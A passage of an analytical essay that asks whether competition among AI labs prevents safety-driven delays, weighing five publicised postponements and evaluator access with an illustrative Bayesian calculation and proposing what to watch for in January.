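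Amodei's stronger example is his September offer to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally, and the White House accord advocated similar steps later that month. The accord may have owed more to the government and the Hugging Face attack than to Anthropic, and advocating such steps is easier than taking them. Whether OpenAI and Google give evaluators comparable access will be more informative.

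### How much five delays can show

The delays are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would cancel a finished but unsafe model with a probability of 0.2 under overwhelming pressure from rivals and 0.5 under mild pressure. The cancellation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the probability of overwhelming pressure from an initial 50% to 29%. If accidents and investigations would have made even a developer under overwhelming pressure cancel 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 and the probability falls only to 44%.

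Moderate racing is much harder to rule out. A developer that pauses for two weeks might have paused for ten if its rivals had been far behind, in which case competition shortened the pause by eight weeks. To detect this, we have to compare the length of a pause with the time the safety work needed. The evidence from August partly favours OpenAI, which kept its largest run on hold and left many other tasks suspended until they met the new security requirements. On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it was still describing how it would resume frontier training more securely.

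The lack of a clear response from rivals is also only weak evidence against a race. In Gan's model, labs may not react to a small slowdown even when they are competing intensely. Most of these delays lasted only weeks, while building a new AI model can take many months.

The five cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, since they involve only two companies and three of them followed the same incidents in the summer. Companies also have a reason to publicise delays but tend to keep cuts in testing quiet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini team made 32 releases between them in the first ten months of 2026. A fair study would have to include the launches that went ahead despite safety concerns, but such concerns rarely become public.

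Researchers will have a better opportunity in January, because they can decide in advance what to look for. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the postponement if Anthropic's safety and security work is not far enough along. If a rival launches a much stronger model in December and Anthropic begins training before it has met its own goals, competition will be a likely explanation. If Anthropic waits despite such a launch, that will be better evidence against racing than the original postponement. Outsiders would need to know the goals before January, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators could record them.
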